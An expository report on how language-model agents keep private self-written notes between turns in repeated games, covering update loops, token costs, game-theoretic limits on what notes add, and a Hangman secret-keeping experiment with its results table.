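# Self-written notes in language-model agents and their effect on play in repeated games

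## How an agent keeps notes between turns

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to such a model in a prompt, carries out the decision in the reply, and then prompts the model again with the next situation. Researchers have had such agents play repeated games, in which the same players play the same game many times and can respond to earlier moves. An agent can repay a favour or punish a betrayal only if it has some record of the earlier rounds when it chooses a move.

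A notes store is text that an agent writes for itself and sees again on later turns, but that other players cannot see. The agent might write down that an opponent has defected twice, or that it plans to forgive one more time. Whether such notes change or improve play depends partly on what information the agent would have without them.

The game that recurs most often in this research is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment to cooperate or to defect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses the customary payoffs, over ten rounds:

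| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A player who defects earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But when both defect they get 1 each, less than the 3 each they would get if both cooperated. A game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma. Over ten rounds, each player earns 30 points if both always cooperate, 25 if they take turns exploiting each other, and 10 if both always defect.

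### Why the past has to go back into the prompt

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as "memory-less functions" because the answer depends on the prompt, the parameters don't change, and no variable carries over between calls. Users of chat services seldom notice this because the service resends the earlier conversation with each new message. Game experiments also put the history in the prompt. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) simulates agents that move around and play with whoever is nearby. At every time step, the program adds an agent's recent meetings with each neighbour to its prompt, with the latest meeting first. Each entry gives the time, both moves and the agent's own payoff.

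Adding earlier text to the prompt does not change the model. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent with added context still rests on a stateless model, and that any persistence it appears to have comes from how someone selects, summarises or appends the earlier text. They therefore warn against treating such systems as ordinary agents. Statelessness also helps experimenters, because the prompt determines exactly how much of the past an agent has access to.

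In the simplest setup, the prompt contains the rules and no history. The experimenter can also show the agent the results of the last round or several rounds. The transcript is the verbatim record of past rounds in the prompt, and the history window is the number of most recent rounds the agent can see. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested nine window lengths between 0 and 80 rounds in four social dilemmas. A window as long as the game gives the agent the full transcript. The agent may also get its own notes, either in place of the transcript or together with a window. The pricing agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) see both the past 100 periods of market data and the "plans and insights" they wrote one period earlier. Their notes can include events that have dropped out of the window.

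In this report, a stateless agent is one whose move depends only on what the current turn shows it. If the turn shows only the other player's last move, a stateless agent can play tit-for-tat by copying that move, but it cannot count how often the other player has defected since the start.

The layout of a transcript may matter less than its presence or length. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same history as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation between layouts ranged from 1.0 to 13.8 percentage points across four models, each playing against a copy of itself. Only one of these differences, 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, was statistically significant. Rewording the description of the agent's character changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by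 75.2 points. With 30 runs per condition, the experiment could have missed modest effects of layout, but it is very unlikely to have missed one that large.

Papers use the phrase "no memory" for several of these arrangements. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, a memory length of zero means no history. *Memory as Asset* (2026) lists ReAct under "Agents With No Memory" because the agent keeps nothing after the task ends. During the task, however, a ReAct agent alternates written reasoning with actions and works from the growing record of both. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) did not let their no-memory poker players write files, but those players still received equivalent game information through the context window, the text a model can take in at once. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) label their two conditions inconsistently. In the main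 text, condition A receives a summary from an earlier tournament and condition B starts with empty notes, but a results table labels A "no memory" and B "with memory".

If an agent with notes outperforms one with no history, the gain may come from seeing the past in any form, and showing the agent the last few turns might have produced it more simply. A gain over an agent that already has the transcript is better evidence that the notes themselves help.

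### The update loop

Let t be the number of the round, o(t) what the current turn displays, m(t) the notes as they stand, a(t) the agent's move, and y(t) the outcome, that is, the other player's move and the points. Keeping notes then takes two steps per round:

a(t) ~ P( · | o(t), m(t) )

m(t+1) = U( m(t), o(t), a(t), y(t) )

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The model gives each possible move a probability, and the program samples one. The action call is the model call that chooses the move. U is the update. If an extra model call writes the new notes from the old notes and the latest events, that call is the update call. Its output is also sampled, so two runs with identical moves can end up with different notes.

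Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop similarly but adds terms for the agent's goals, a reward signal and a reading step that selects part of a large store. In a small game, the notes are usually short enough for the agent to read in full.

The other ways of supplying the past are special cases of U. If U only appends the latest round to m(t), m is the transcript. If it also deletes everything older than k rounds, m is a history window of length k. If it always returns an empty text, the agent is stateless. A model that rewrites its notes freely could imitate any of these, and it can also store things that a record of moves doesn't contain, such as an intention.

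Three invented rounds show the loop at work. Agent A keeps notes, and an update call rewrites them after each round.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Points (A, B) | A's notes after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | B cooperated. Keep cooperating while B does. |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | B defected in round 2, unprovoked. Defect once, then offer cooperation again. |
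| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | B defected once and came back. I have paid B back. Cooperate in round 4; if B defects again, defect twice. |

In round 3 the action call receives the notes from round 2 and returns "defect". A stateless agent given only the rules would get the same prompt in rounds 1 and 3, so it would be equally likely to defect in both. By round 4 each player has 8 points, and A's prompt contains only the latest set of notes.

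Those notes contain a mistake. B chose to cooperate in round 3 before seeing A's defection, so B cannot respond to it until round 4. If B then defects, A, following its notes, would count this as a second offence and defect twice, although B may only be retaliating. The transcript would have shown the order of events. More generally, Du points out that what an agent writes shapes its later decisions, which shape what it writes next, so one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

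Omissions from the notes also persist. Du describes "summarization drift", in which rare details tend to drop out each time a model condenses its record, leaving a bland, generic history after several passes. A single defection in round 2 might disappear by round 50. Ideally, Du says, memory would be a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the agent needs to choose well and may discard the rest. How much the agent needs depends on the opponent. A need only know its own last move if the opponent copies that move, but it needs a count of its own defections if the opponent forgives two and never a third.

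A private store lets an agent keep a secret over many turns, as a hangman player must after thinking of a word. An agent that has only the public conversation sees the blanks and guessed letters on its next call, but not the word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) proves that such an agent cannot both leave the secret undetermined by the public record and stay consistent with one fixed secret. An agent with a private working memory can do both. In a prisoner's dilemma, the secret might be a decision to defect in round 90. An agent that has only the transcript must make that decision again on every call, and may decide differently.

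### Four ways to write the notes

Agents differ in when they write notes and what triggers the writing. The approach that uses the least compute is to write the notes in the same reply as the move. *CarryOn* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long tasks with software tools and customers, requires every response to include five fields: what is done, what is open, what comes next, whether the agent needs a returned value, and which tools it has already inspected. Each entry must fit into 128 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and replaces the previous entry. The pricing agents mentioned above also write their plans and insights in the same call that sets the price.

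The model writes this kind of note in the same reply as its move, before the move has a result. It produces the move a(t) and the next note m(t+1) from the current observation o(t) and the existing note m(t), without the result y(t). The next turn must therefore show the agent that result, or the agent never learns it. To prevent confusion, *CarryOn* instructs the model that a memory entry is not evidence that work succeeded. Because a model generates text from left to right, a plan placed before the move in the reply can influence that move as well as the next one.

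A separate update call runs after the round, when the model can see the outcome. This requires a second call, which also gives the model another chance to think about the opponent, so better play may come from the extra thinking as much as from the stored text. The update call can also leave the notes unchanged. In *Poker Arena*, the model reviews each finished hand and may answer that its notes need no update, in which case m(t+1) = m(t).

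With a file tool, the model decides when to write. *SelfMem* (2026) formalizes this as an update rule in which the memory stays the same at each step unless the agent chooses a write action, which edits it. Lin and Hou's poker players kept a file that they could read and rewrite between hands. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives its agent two text files, an episodic one for events and a semantic one for general knowledge. The files have a header with instructions for the agent to imagine its future self reading them and to rewrite any belief that turns out to be false.

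A file helps only if its contents get back into a prompt. According to *Memorix* (2026), which studies how agents select from stored memory, current systems load rule files such as AGENTS.md automatically and in full, whereas an ordinary file enters the context only when the agent opens it. In *Is this machine playing?*, the whole semantic file returns to the context after each reset, but only a one-line summary of each episodic entry does. An agent with a file tool can therefore fail to write notes or fail to read them, and an experiment that only offers the tool cannot separate these failures from the value of the notes.

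In the last arrangement, notes are written only after a game ends. In *From Player to Master* (2026), a separate memory model acts as a "Game Strategy Curator" between repeated games. It reads the log and updates a file that lists hypotheses about the opponent, with a count of how often it has observed each pattern, and ends with a strategy section. The playing model receives only the strategy section, while the curator gets the whole file back the next time. Notes written this way can draw on a complete game, but they can help only in later games.

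| Way of writing | Extra model calls | Outcome of the latest move | What triggers a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the action call | None | Missing until the next turn | The required output format, every turn |
| In a separate update call | One per round | Included | The schedule, though the model may decline |
| Through a file tool | As many as the agent chooses | Included if the agent writes afterwards | The model |
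| As a reflection after the game | One or more per game | Included, with the rest of the game | The end of the game |

Automatic summaries resemble an agent's notes but work differently. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that have both and operate ordinary software through the screen. When the history grows too long for the model's input, the system condenses the older part. Notes sit in a separate store, and the agent writes one when it comes across something it expects to need, such as a spreadsheet total that belongs in a later report.

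### What agents put in their notes

The content of notes falls into five classes, which the following invented entries illustrate for a long prisoner's dilemma.

| Class | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Facts | B defected in rounds 2, 9 and 17. |
| Opponent models | B copies my previous move, so a defection now will cost me the next round. |
| Plans and promises | Cooperate until round 95, then defect. |
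| General lessons | In games of unknown length, early defection has cost me more than it won. |
| Instructions to oneself | Before choosing, check whether B's last defection followed one of mine. |

An opponent model is an agent's description of how another player behaves and what that player will do next. Anyone with the transcript can check a note that states a fact, and can test an opponent model by comparing its predictions with later moves. Plans cannot be checked this way, because the moves so far do not determine them. A general lesson is of little use in the game it came from, but may help or mislead the agent in the next one.

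Other systems classify notes differently. NorthCUA's note tool offers six labels (facts, constraints, decisions, corrections, precautions and checkpoints), which suit office work better than play against an opponent, because an opponent model would have to be stored as a fact, and a wrong one would then look as reliable as a number copied from a spreadsheet. Much of the literature follows *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which borrows its terms from psychology. Working memory holds what the agent is using for the current decision. Episodic memory holds past experience, semantic memory holds knowledge about the world, and procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. In this scheme, facts about past rounds are episodic, and opponent models and general lessons are semantic. An agent's instructions to itself serve partly as procedural memory, written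 in plain text.

Lin and Hou grade opponent models by depth on a six-level scale. Notes at level 0 contain nothing specific to an opponent, and notes at level 1 give a frequency, such as how often a player folds. Level 2 names a trait ("aggressive player"), and level 3 makes a conditional prediction, such as "when he checks, he is probably weak". At level 4 the agent bases its own plan on the model, and at level 5 it describes how the opponent sees the agent. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, a level 1 note might read "B defects 30 per cent of the time" and a level 5 note "B expects me to forgive, and will try another defection". The scale does not measure accuracy, so a confident level 5 note can be false.

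The content of notes also depends on what the designer asked for. The *Poker Arena* prompt tells the model to record opponent profiles and lessons about its own image at the table, and to leave out specific cards, chip counts and exact bets. *Is this machine playing?* asks for entries about past events and excludes plans, whereas *CarryOn* includes a field for the next intended step. Counts of the kinds of notes in such systems therefore reflect the prompt as well as the model.

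### What notes cost

Notes save tokens in a long game, though less than one might expect. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma lasts 100 rounds, the record of each round takes 60 tokens, and the notes take 300. An agent with the full transcript reads no history in round 1, 60 tokens in round 2, and so on up to 5,940 in round 100, for a total of 60 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 297,000 tokens.

If the agent keeps notes and updates them in a separate call, the action calls use 100 × 300 = 30,000 input tokens. The update calls use 100 × 360 = 36,000 input tokens for the old notes and the latest round. They also produce up to 100 × 300 = 30,000 output tokens, or fewer if the model sometimes leaves the notes unchanged. The total is at most 96,000 tokens, about a third of the number used with the transcript.

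| Past supplied to the agent over 100 rounds | Tokens read | Tokens written as notes |
|---|---|---|
| Last round only | about 6,000 | none |
| Window of 10 rounds | about 57,000 | none |
| Full transcript | 297,000 | none |
| Notes written in the action call, plus the last round | about 36,000 | up to 30,000 |
| Notes with a separate update call | about 66,000 | up to 30,000 |
| Notes with a separate update call, plus a window of 10 rounds | about 123,000 | up to 30,000 |

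The total number of tokens needed to reread the transcript grows with the square of the number of rounds, while the total for notes grows in proportion to the number of rounds. On these figures, the two totals are equal at 33 rounds. Notes use more tokens than rereading everything in shorter games, but at 1,000 rounds they use 960,000 tokens, compared with about 30 million for the transcript. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) similarly adds the tokens read by the writing model to those read by the answering model. In its question-answering tasks, one saved state can serve many questions, which spreads the tokens used to write it across those questions. In a repeated game, each version of the notes serves a single move before the next update may replace it.

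Prices can reverse the result. Providers commonly charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. At five times the price, the 30,000 written tokens cost as much as 150,000 read ones, which brings the total for notes to the equivalent of 216,000 read tokens. Many providers also give a discount when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed. Singla and colleagues report discounts of 90 per cent for Anthropic's models and 50 per cent for those of OpenAI and xAI. A transcript benefits fully because each round only adds to its end. At a 90 per cent discount, rereading it for 100 rounds costs about as much as 35,000 tokens at full price, well below the cost of notes. Notes that change every round gain little from the discount. Each update call must also repeat its instructions, which at 500 tokens would add another 50,000 before any discount.

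At 6,000 tokens, the complete transcript of 100 rounds also fits easily within the context windows of more than 100,000 tokens that Du mentions. A designer who gives an agent notes in a game of this length needs a reason other than saving space, such as improving play, letting the agent plan privately or giving researchers a text to read.

### Origins and present use

*Generative Agents*, one of two 2023 papers that set the pattern for agents' notes, placed 25 characters, each run by a language model, in a simulated small town. Each character had a "memory stream", a list of timestamped observations in plain language. Before a character acted, the program scored each entry for how recently the character had used it, how important the model had rated it on a scale from 1 to 10, and how closely it matched the present situation. The highest-scoring entries went into the prompt, as many as would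 fit. When the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the model wrote reflections, or general conclusions drawn from the observations. These went into the same stream and could be retrieved later. With observations alone, one character chose the neighbour he passed most often as his preferred companion. Reflections were meant to let him choose someone who shared his interests.

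*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied written reflection to repeated attempts at the same task. One model acts, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call uses the score and the record of the attempt to write a short text on what went wrong. The agent sees that text on its next try, and usually keeps one to three such texts. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, an agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials, while the same agent without them stopped improving after six or seven. On a set of questions that required reasoning, reflections added 8 percentage points beyond what the agent gained from seeing the record of its most recent attempt. Access to past attempts was roughly the same in both conditions, so the added gain can be attributed to the written lesson. However, the task stayed the same from one trial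 to the next, whereas an opponent in a repeated game can change strategy in response to the agent.

Stored text of this kind has since become common. When the pricing agents of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* first ran in December 2023, the experimenters had to build the notes mechanism themselves. According to a later version of the paper, a memory module with the same function is now a standard component of language-model agents. *PromptPET* (2026) calls the shift to agents with lasting memory "pervasive" and finds it in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in web browsers with built-in agents and in general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, also covers stores that can't be read like a notebook, such as model parameters and knowledge graphs. Much of what the consumer products store is about their users. *PromptPET* describes systems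 that turn past conversations into a profile of a person's interests, goals and beliefs, and some now let users move that profile between applications.

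## What game theory says notes can add

The update loop has the same structure as an earlier economic model of repeated games. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), each player chooses a machine with a finite number of internal states. An output rule gives the move for each state, and a transition rule gives the next state based on the current one and the other player's latest move. For an agent with notes, the state is the text of the notes, the action call serves as the output rule, and the update call serves as the transition rule. Rubinstein's rules are deterministic, but a language model samples its replies, so both of the agent's rules have some randomness.

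### How many different notes a strategy needs

Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the opponent's last move determines which comes next. A strategy that cooperates until the opponent first defects, then defects forever, also needs two states, but no move leads back from the second to the first. A strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then cooperates again needs at least four, because the machine has to track how many rounds of punishment remain.

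*Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) generalizes this count. An agent needs different notes for two histories only if it would play differently from then on, and the number of different ways it might continue equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play its strategy. An agent that forgives two defections but never a third needs only four different notes (no defections, one, two, and three or more), however long the game lasts. A fixed-length window of recent history can't replace these notes, because old defections drop out of it. But as *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) points out, finite machines can play every deterministic strategy that looks back a fixed number of rounds.

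The length of a note therefore rarely limits which strategies a model can follow. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^900 possible 300-word notes, far more than any sensible strategy needs. It is harder for the model to write the right entry and then act on it.

Rubinstein's main result is that two players cannot settle into permanent cooperation if they care first about their average payoff and, when payoffs are equal, prefer a machine with fewer states. If both always cooperate, neither machine enters its punishing state, so each player would rather remove it, and then nothing deters the other from defecting. Notes could lose a threat in a similar way. The update prompt in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* includes an instruction to remove or revise obsolete entries, and after fifty rounds of cooperation, a note to punish defection might look obsolete. But the opponent cannot see the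 notes, so it would discover the missing threat only by defecting.

### What the transcript does not contain

Suppose an agent sees both its notes and the full transcript, and its update call always writes the same notes after the same events. Anyone with the transcript could then work out the notes by applying the update rule from round 1 onward. The notes would add no information to the transcript, and an agent that reasoned perfectly would play just as well without them.

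Real agents do not reason perfectly, so a shorter record may still help. A note that reads "one round of punishment left" is easier to act on than a list of eighty rounds of moves. In some experiments, longer transcripts made agents less cooperative. A stored plan also saves the agent from having to work out its plan again on every call.

Notes can also record the result of a private random choice, which the transcript doesn't contain. In a prisoner's dilemma this may add little, because an agent can get the same effect by randomising as it plays. Say an agent wants to defect exactly once in the next three rounds, at a time the opponent can't predict. With notes, it can pick the round at random and write it down. Without notes, it can defect with probability 1/3 in the first round, with probability 1/2 in the second if it has not yet defected, and with certainty in the third if it still has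 not. Either way, each round has a 1/3 chance of being the one in which it defects. To do this without notes, the agent only needs to see its own earlier moves and randomise accurately, though a language model may randomise badly.

When an agent's notes replace the transcript, they must also contain enough information for the next update, not just the next move. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, in *Should I Remember More Than You?*, call a summary recursive if the old summary and the latest round are enough to produce the new one. LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, give an example of a summary that fails this test: the number of times the other player cooperated in the last two rounds. If the count is one and the other player now defects, the new count is one if the cooperation came in the more recent round, and zero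 if it came in the earlier one. A note that reads "B cooperated once in the last two rounds" may be enough to choose the next move, but the update call cannot bring it up to date unless the note also records which round it was.

### Two ways to punish a defection

The following example, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows what an agent can achieve by keeping a counter in its notes. The discount factor, d, is between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth d points now, a point in the round after that is worth d², and so on. One can also read d as the probability that the game continues after each round.

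Both players start by cooperating and agree on how to respond to a defection. Under permanent punishment, both defect in every round afterwards. Under a punishment of fixed length, both defect for that many rounds and then return to cooperation. A player who considers defecting in round 1 compares these payoffs:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
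| Defect, then permanent punishment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect, then two rounds of punishment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect, then one round of punishment | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Defecting gains 2 points at once and costs 2 points in every round of punishment. With permanent punishment, defection does not pay if

2 ≤ 2(d + d² + d³ + …) = 2d / (1 − d),

which holds when d is at least 0.5. With two rounds of punishment, the condition is d + d² ≥ 1, which requires d to be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. With one round it is d ≥ 1, so a single round is never enough if players discount the future at all. Three rounds work from about 0.544 and five from about 0.509.

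An agent that sees only the last round can carry out permanent punishment without notes. It cooperates in the first round and after any round in which both players cooperated, and defects otherwise. After the first defection both players defect, so the last round always contains a defection and the punishment never stops. *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* lists this strategy, known as the grim trigger, among the one-round-memory strategies that can support a cooperative equilibrium.

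The same agent cannot punish for exactly two rounds. If the opponent defects in round 10, the agent should defect in rounds 11 and 12 and cooperate in round 13. But before both round 12 and round 13, it sees only that both players defected in the previous round, so it cannot tell when to stop. A counter in the notes, such as "one round of punishment left", solves the problem. Showing the agent the last two rounds also works, as long as both players defect throughout the punishment. If d is between 0.5 and 0.618, however, the counter does not help deter defection, because only punishments longer than two rounds work in that range.

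### What one false entry does

Forgiveness becomes valuable when agents make mistakes in their records. Suppose each of two players wrongly records a defection with probability 0.02 per round, and both use permanent punishment. The probability that at least one of them makes this error in a given round is

1 − 0.98² = 0.0396,

so the first false entry comes after about 25 rounds on average (1/0.0396). The player who made it starts to defect. The other correctly records these defections and defects as well, and cooperation is over. In a game of 100 rounds, the probability that neither player ever makes the error is 0.98^200, or less than 2 per cent.

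Punishing for two rounds avoids permanent defection but does not restore cooperation either, if each player keeps a private counter. Suppose A wrongly records a defection by B and there are no further errors. A starts a punishment that B does not expect, and B treats it as a new offence:

| Round after the error | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, first round of punishment | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
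| 2 | Defects, second round of punishment | Defects, first round of punishment | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects, second round of punishment | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects, first round of a new punishment | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

Round 4 repeats round 1, and the cycle continues indefinitely, with each player averaging 2 points per round. If A did not retaliate for B's defection in round 3, both would cooperate again from round 4. A counter gives A no reason to hold back, but a fuller note might, if it recorded that A had defected first and that B could be responding to that.

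Of the three strategies, tit-for-tat requires the most patience from players. A player who defects once against it and then cooperates gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, so d must be at least 2/3 to deter the defection. After one false entry, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round.

| Strategy of both players | Smallest d at which defection does not pay | States needed | Average points per round after one false entry |
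|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent punishment | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Two rounds of punishment | 0.618 | 3 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.667 | 2 | 2.5 |

Harsher punishment deters players who are less patient, but it loses more when a record is wrong. Whether better notes improve play depends on both their accuracy and the strategy that uses them.

### Why theory does not predict more cooperation

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Repeated games usually have many. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, an equilibrium exists for almost any possible division of points, provided each player gets more than it could secure against the worst the other could do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 point per round by defecting. Two patient players can therefore sustain an average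 of 3 points each by cooperating, 2.5 each by taking turns defecting, or 4 for one and 1.5 for the other. It is also an equilibrium for both players to defect in every round.

Limiting players to finite machines hardly changes this. Rubinstein describes machines that step through an agreed cycle of moves and switch permanently to defection if the other player departs from it. Kalai and Stanford show that strategies with finitely many states can approximate every subgame perfect equilibrium payoff as closely as desired. These equilibria are more demanding because players must also be willing to carry out their threats. Reliable notes could support any of these arrangements, including very unequal ones, and the theorem gives no reason to expect agents to choose the cooperative ones.

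In a game with a known last round, more memory can even work against cooperation. Neither player has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium again if the players' strategies are carried out by machines with a limited number of states. The machines can have as many states as the game has rounds, or more, as long as the limit on one of them grows less than exponentially with the length of the game.

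### Long memory against a forgetful opponent

When the same two players repeat the same game indefinitely and care about their average scores, an agent with a complete record has no advantage over one that remembers only the last round. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

Let X be the player with the short memory and Y the player with the long one. Call the recent history that both remember H0 and the older history that only Y remembers H1. Y may choose its move y in a complicated way that depends on both. Now replace Y with a player that looks only at H0 and chooses each move with the probability

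q(y | H0) = Σ P(y | H0, H1) × P(H1 | H0),

where the sum runs over all the older histories. This is simply how often the original Y makes the move y after the recent history H0. If X remembers one round, q consists of four numbers: how often Y cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Given H0, X's move does not depend on H1, so each pair of moves occurs as often as before, and both players' average scores stay the same. From X's point of view, Y's long memory was only an elaborate random number generator.

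The result holds even when X treats Y badly. In an example from Press and Dyson, X remembers one round and cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after X cooperated and Y defected, 7/26 after X defected and Y cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever Y does, X's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives X about 3.73 points per round and Y about 1.91. While X's strategy stays fixed, Y can't improve on that by keeping notes, however long. If X might change its strategy in response to Y's play, Y could refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, and a record of X's past concessions could then be useful.

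Later work has extended the theorem to players who discount the future. LaPorte and colleagues show that if X bases its moves on a recursive summary of the last k rounds, Y can replace any strategy with one based on the same summary without changing either player's payoff. Levínský and colleagues had already shown that a best reply to a strategy based on a recursive summary needs only that summary, even if the summary covers the whole game. According to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), if an opponent reacts only to the agent's last n moves, the agent has a best reply that depends only on those n moves.

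The summary must be recursive. In a counterexample from Levínský and colleagues, player 1 rewards player 2 in round 2 for choosing move 1 in round 1, and in round 4 for choosing move 2 in round 3. Player 1's summary has the same value before rounds 1 and 3. If player 2 relies on that summary alone, it must choose move 1 with the same probability in both rounds, so it cannot be sure of both rewards. If it also counts the rounds, it can collect both. Counting also helps when the game has a fixed ending. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that punishes defection permanently, the best reply is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout. An agent that sees only the last round cannot do this unless the prompt gives the round number or the agent keeps count in its notes.

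An agent also has to find out what its opponent is doing. The theorem guarantees that a good short-memory reply exists, but Press and Dyson note that Y would have to play or simulate the game for long enough to calculate it. An opponent model in the notes could store what the agent learns, though a full transcript contains the same evidence. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, analyses agents that infer their opponents' strategies from the history of play and respond to a guess drawn from those beliefs. Such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their initial beliefs give some weight to the truth and the game meets certain conditions, which exclude rock-paper-scissors, for example. The proof does not require private notes, but it assumes that the agents update their beliefs correctly, and notes might make this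 easier for a real model.

The advantage of a longer record is clearest when an agent faces many opponents. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) simulated populations of 100 players and designed one type that uses its full history with each opponent. It spends its first ten rounds against a stranger choosing moves that reveal as much as possible about the stranger's strategy. It then cooperates with players that seem to be its own type and chooses the response with the highest payoff against the others. When 5 per cent of moves were flipped at random, ten rounds were enough to recognise 98 per cent of players using the hardest strategy to identify, but this meant misjudging 10 per cent of its own type. A single player of this type took over populations of six well-known strategies, which remember only one round, between 2 and 58 times as often as a player with no advantage would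 have. None of the six ever took over a population of the new type.

This is consistent with Press and Dyson's theorem, which concerns how two players score against each other. In a population, success also depends on how well players of the same type do together, and they need a record to recognise each other. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found a similar advantage for long memories among 164 strategies, some of which evolved an opening sequence of moves that worked as a secret handshake. Experiments that pair one agent with one fixed, simple opponent are therefore poorly suited to detecting the benefits of notes.

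### Keeping a secret

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* proves that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot always answer consistently with its secret while the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. The proof compares two secrets that fit the same conversation. Suppose the board shows "_ a t" and the guesser has not yet tried C or H, so the word could be "cat" or "hat". If the guesser asks whether the word contains a C, the host must answer yes for "cat" and no for "hat". But the host sees the same conversation in both cases, so it answers yes with the same probability in both. Even if it answers at random, it will be wrong at least some of the time in one case or the other. If the host has the word in its notes, its prompt differs between the two cases, so it can answer correctly in each.

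A host without notes could still avoid contradicting itself in front of the guesser. On each turn, it could pick a word that fits everything so far and answer as if that had been the secret all along. In a trial of commercial chat services in November 2025, Gemini 3 did much the same by accident. The summary of its hidden reasoning showed that it chose "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the user asked about the letter A on the next turn, it had switched to "JUNGLE" and answered that there was none. Both words have six letters, so its public replies were consistent. Similarly, opponents in a prisoner's dilemma respond to moves and never learn whether an agent had a plan. The theorem shows that notes make it possible to commit to a secret, but it does not show that an agent without them must score fewer points.

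To detect the missing commitment, the experimenters split one conversation into several. A simple program plays four turns of Hangman with the agent, and the experimenters then make six copies of the conversation. In one copy, the program asks the agent to reveal its word. In each of the other five, it asks whether the secret is a particular word. All five words fit the board, and one of them is the revealed word. The agent passes if it has not given the secret away earlier, says yes to the revealed word and says no to the other four. An agent that answered the five questions by coin toss would pass about 3 per cent of the time. In a second task, the agent plays a patient with a hidden illness, and the program asks about symptoms.

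The experimenters compared several ways of supplying memory, with 50 runs for each combination of design, model and task. One design keeps all of the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns. The autonomous designs give the agent tools for editing private notes and let it decide when to use them. The workflow designs make a separate update call on every turn. They also tested four existing memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS), which store pieces of the conversation and retrieve those that seem relevant. The table gives the percentage of runs passed, with Hangman first and the illness task second.

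| Design | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Four retrieval systems, range | 0–6 / 0–4 | 6–14 / 2–50 | 2–6 / 8–20 | 2–8 / 6–28 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Autonomous, rewrites all notes | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Autonomous, patches notes | 34 / 42 | 46 / 68 | 6 / 10 | 92 / 34 |
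| Autonomous, adds and deletes lines | 26 / 56 | 42 / 56 | 8 / 10 | 74 / 30 |
| Workflow, rewrites all notes | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |
| Workflow, patches notes | 30 / 64 | 94 / 92 | 76 / 20 | 100 / 56 |
| Workflow, adds and deletes lines | 56 / 44 | 84 / 90 | 82 / 16 | 100 / 52 |

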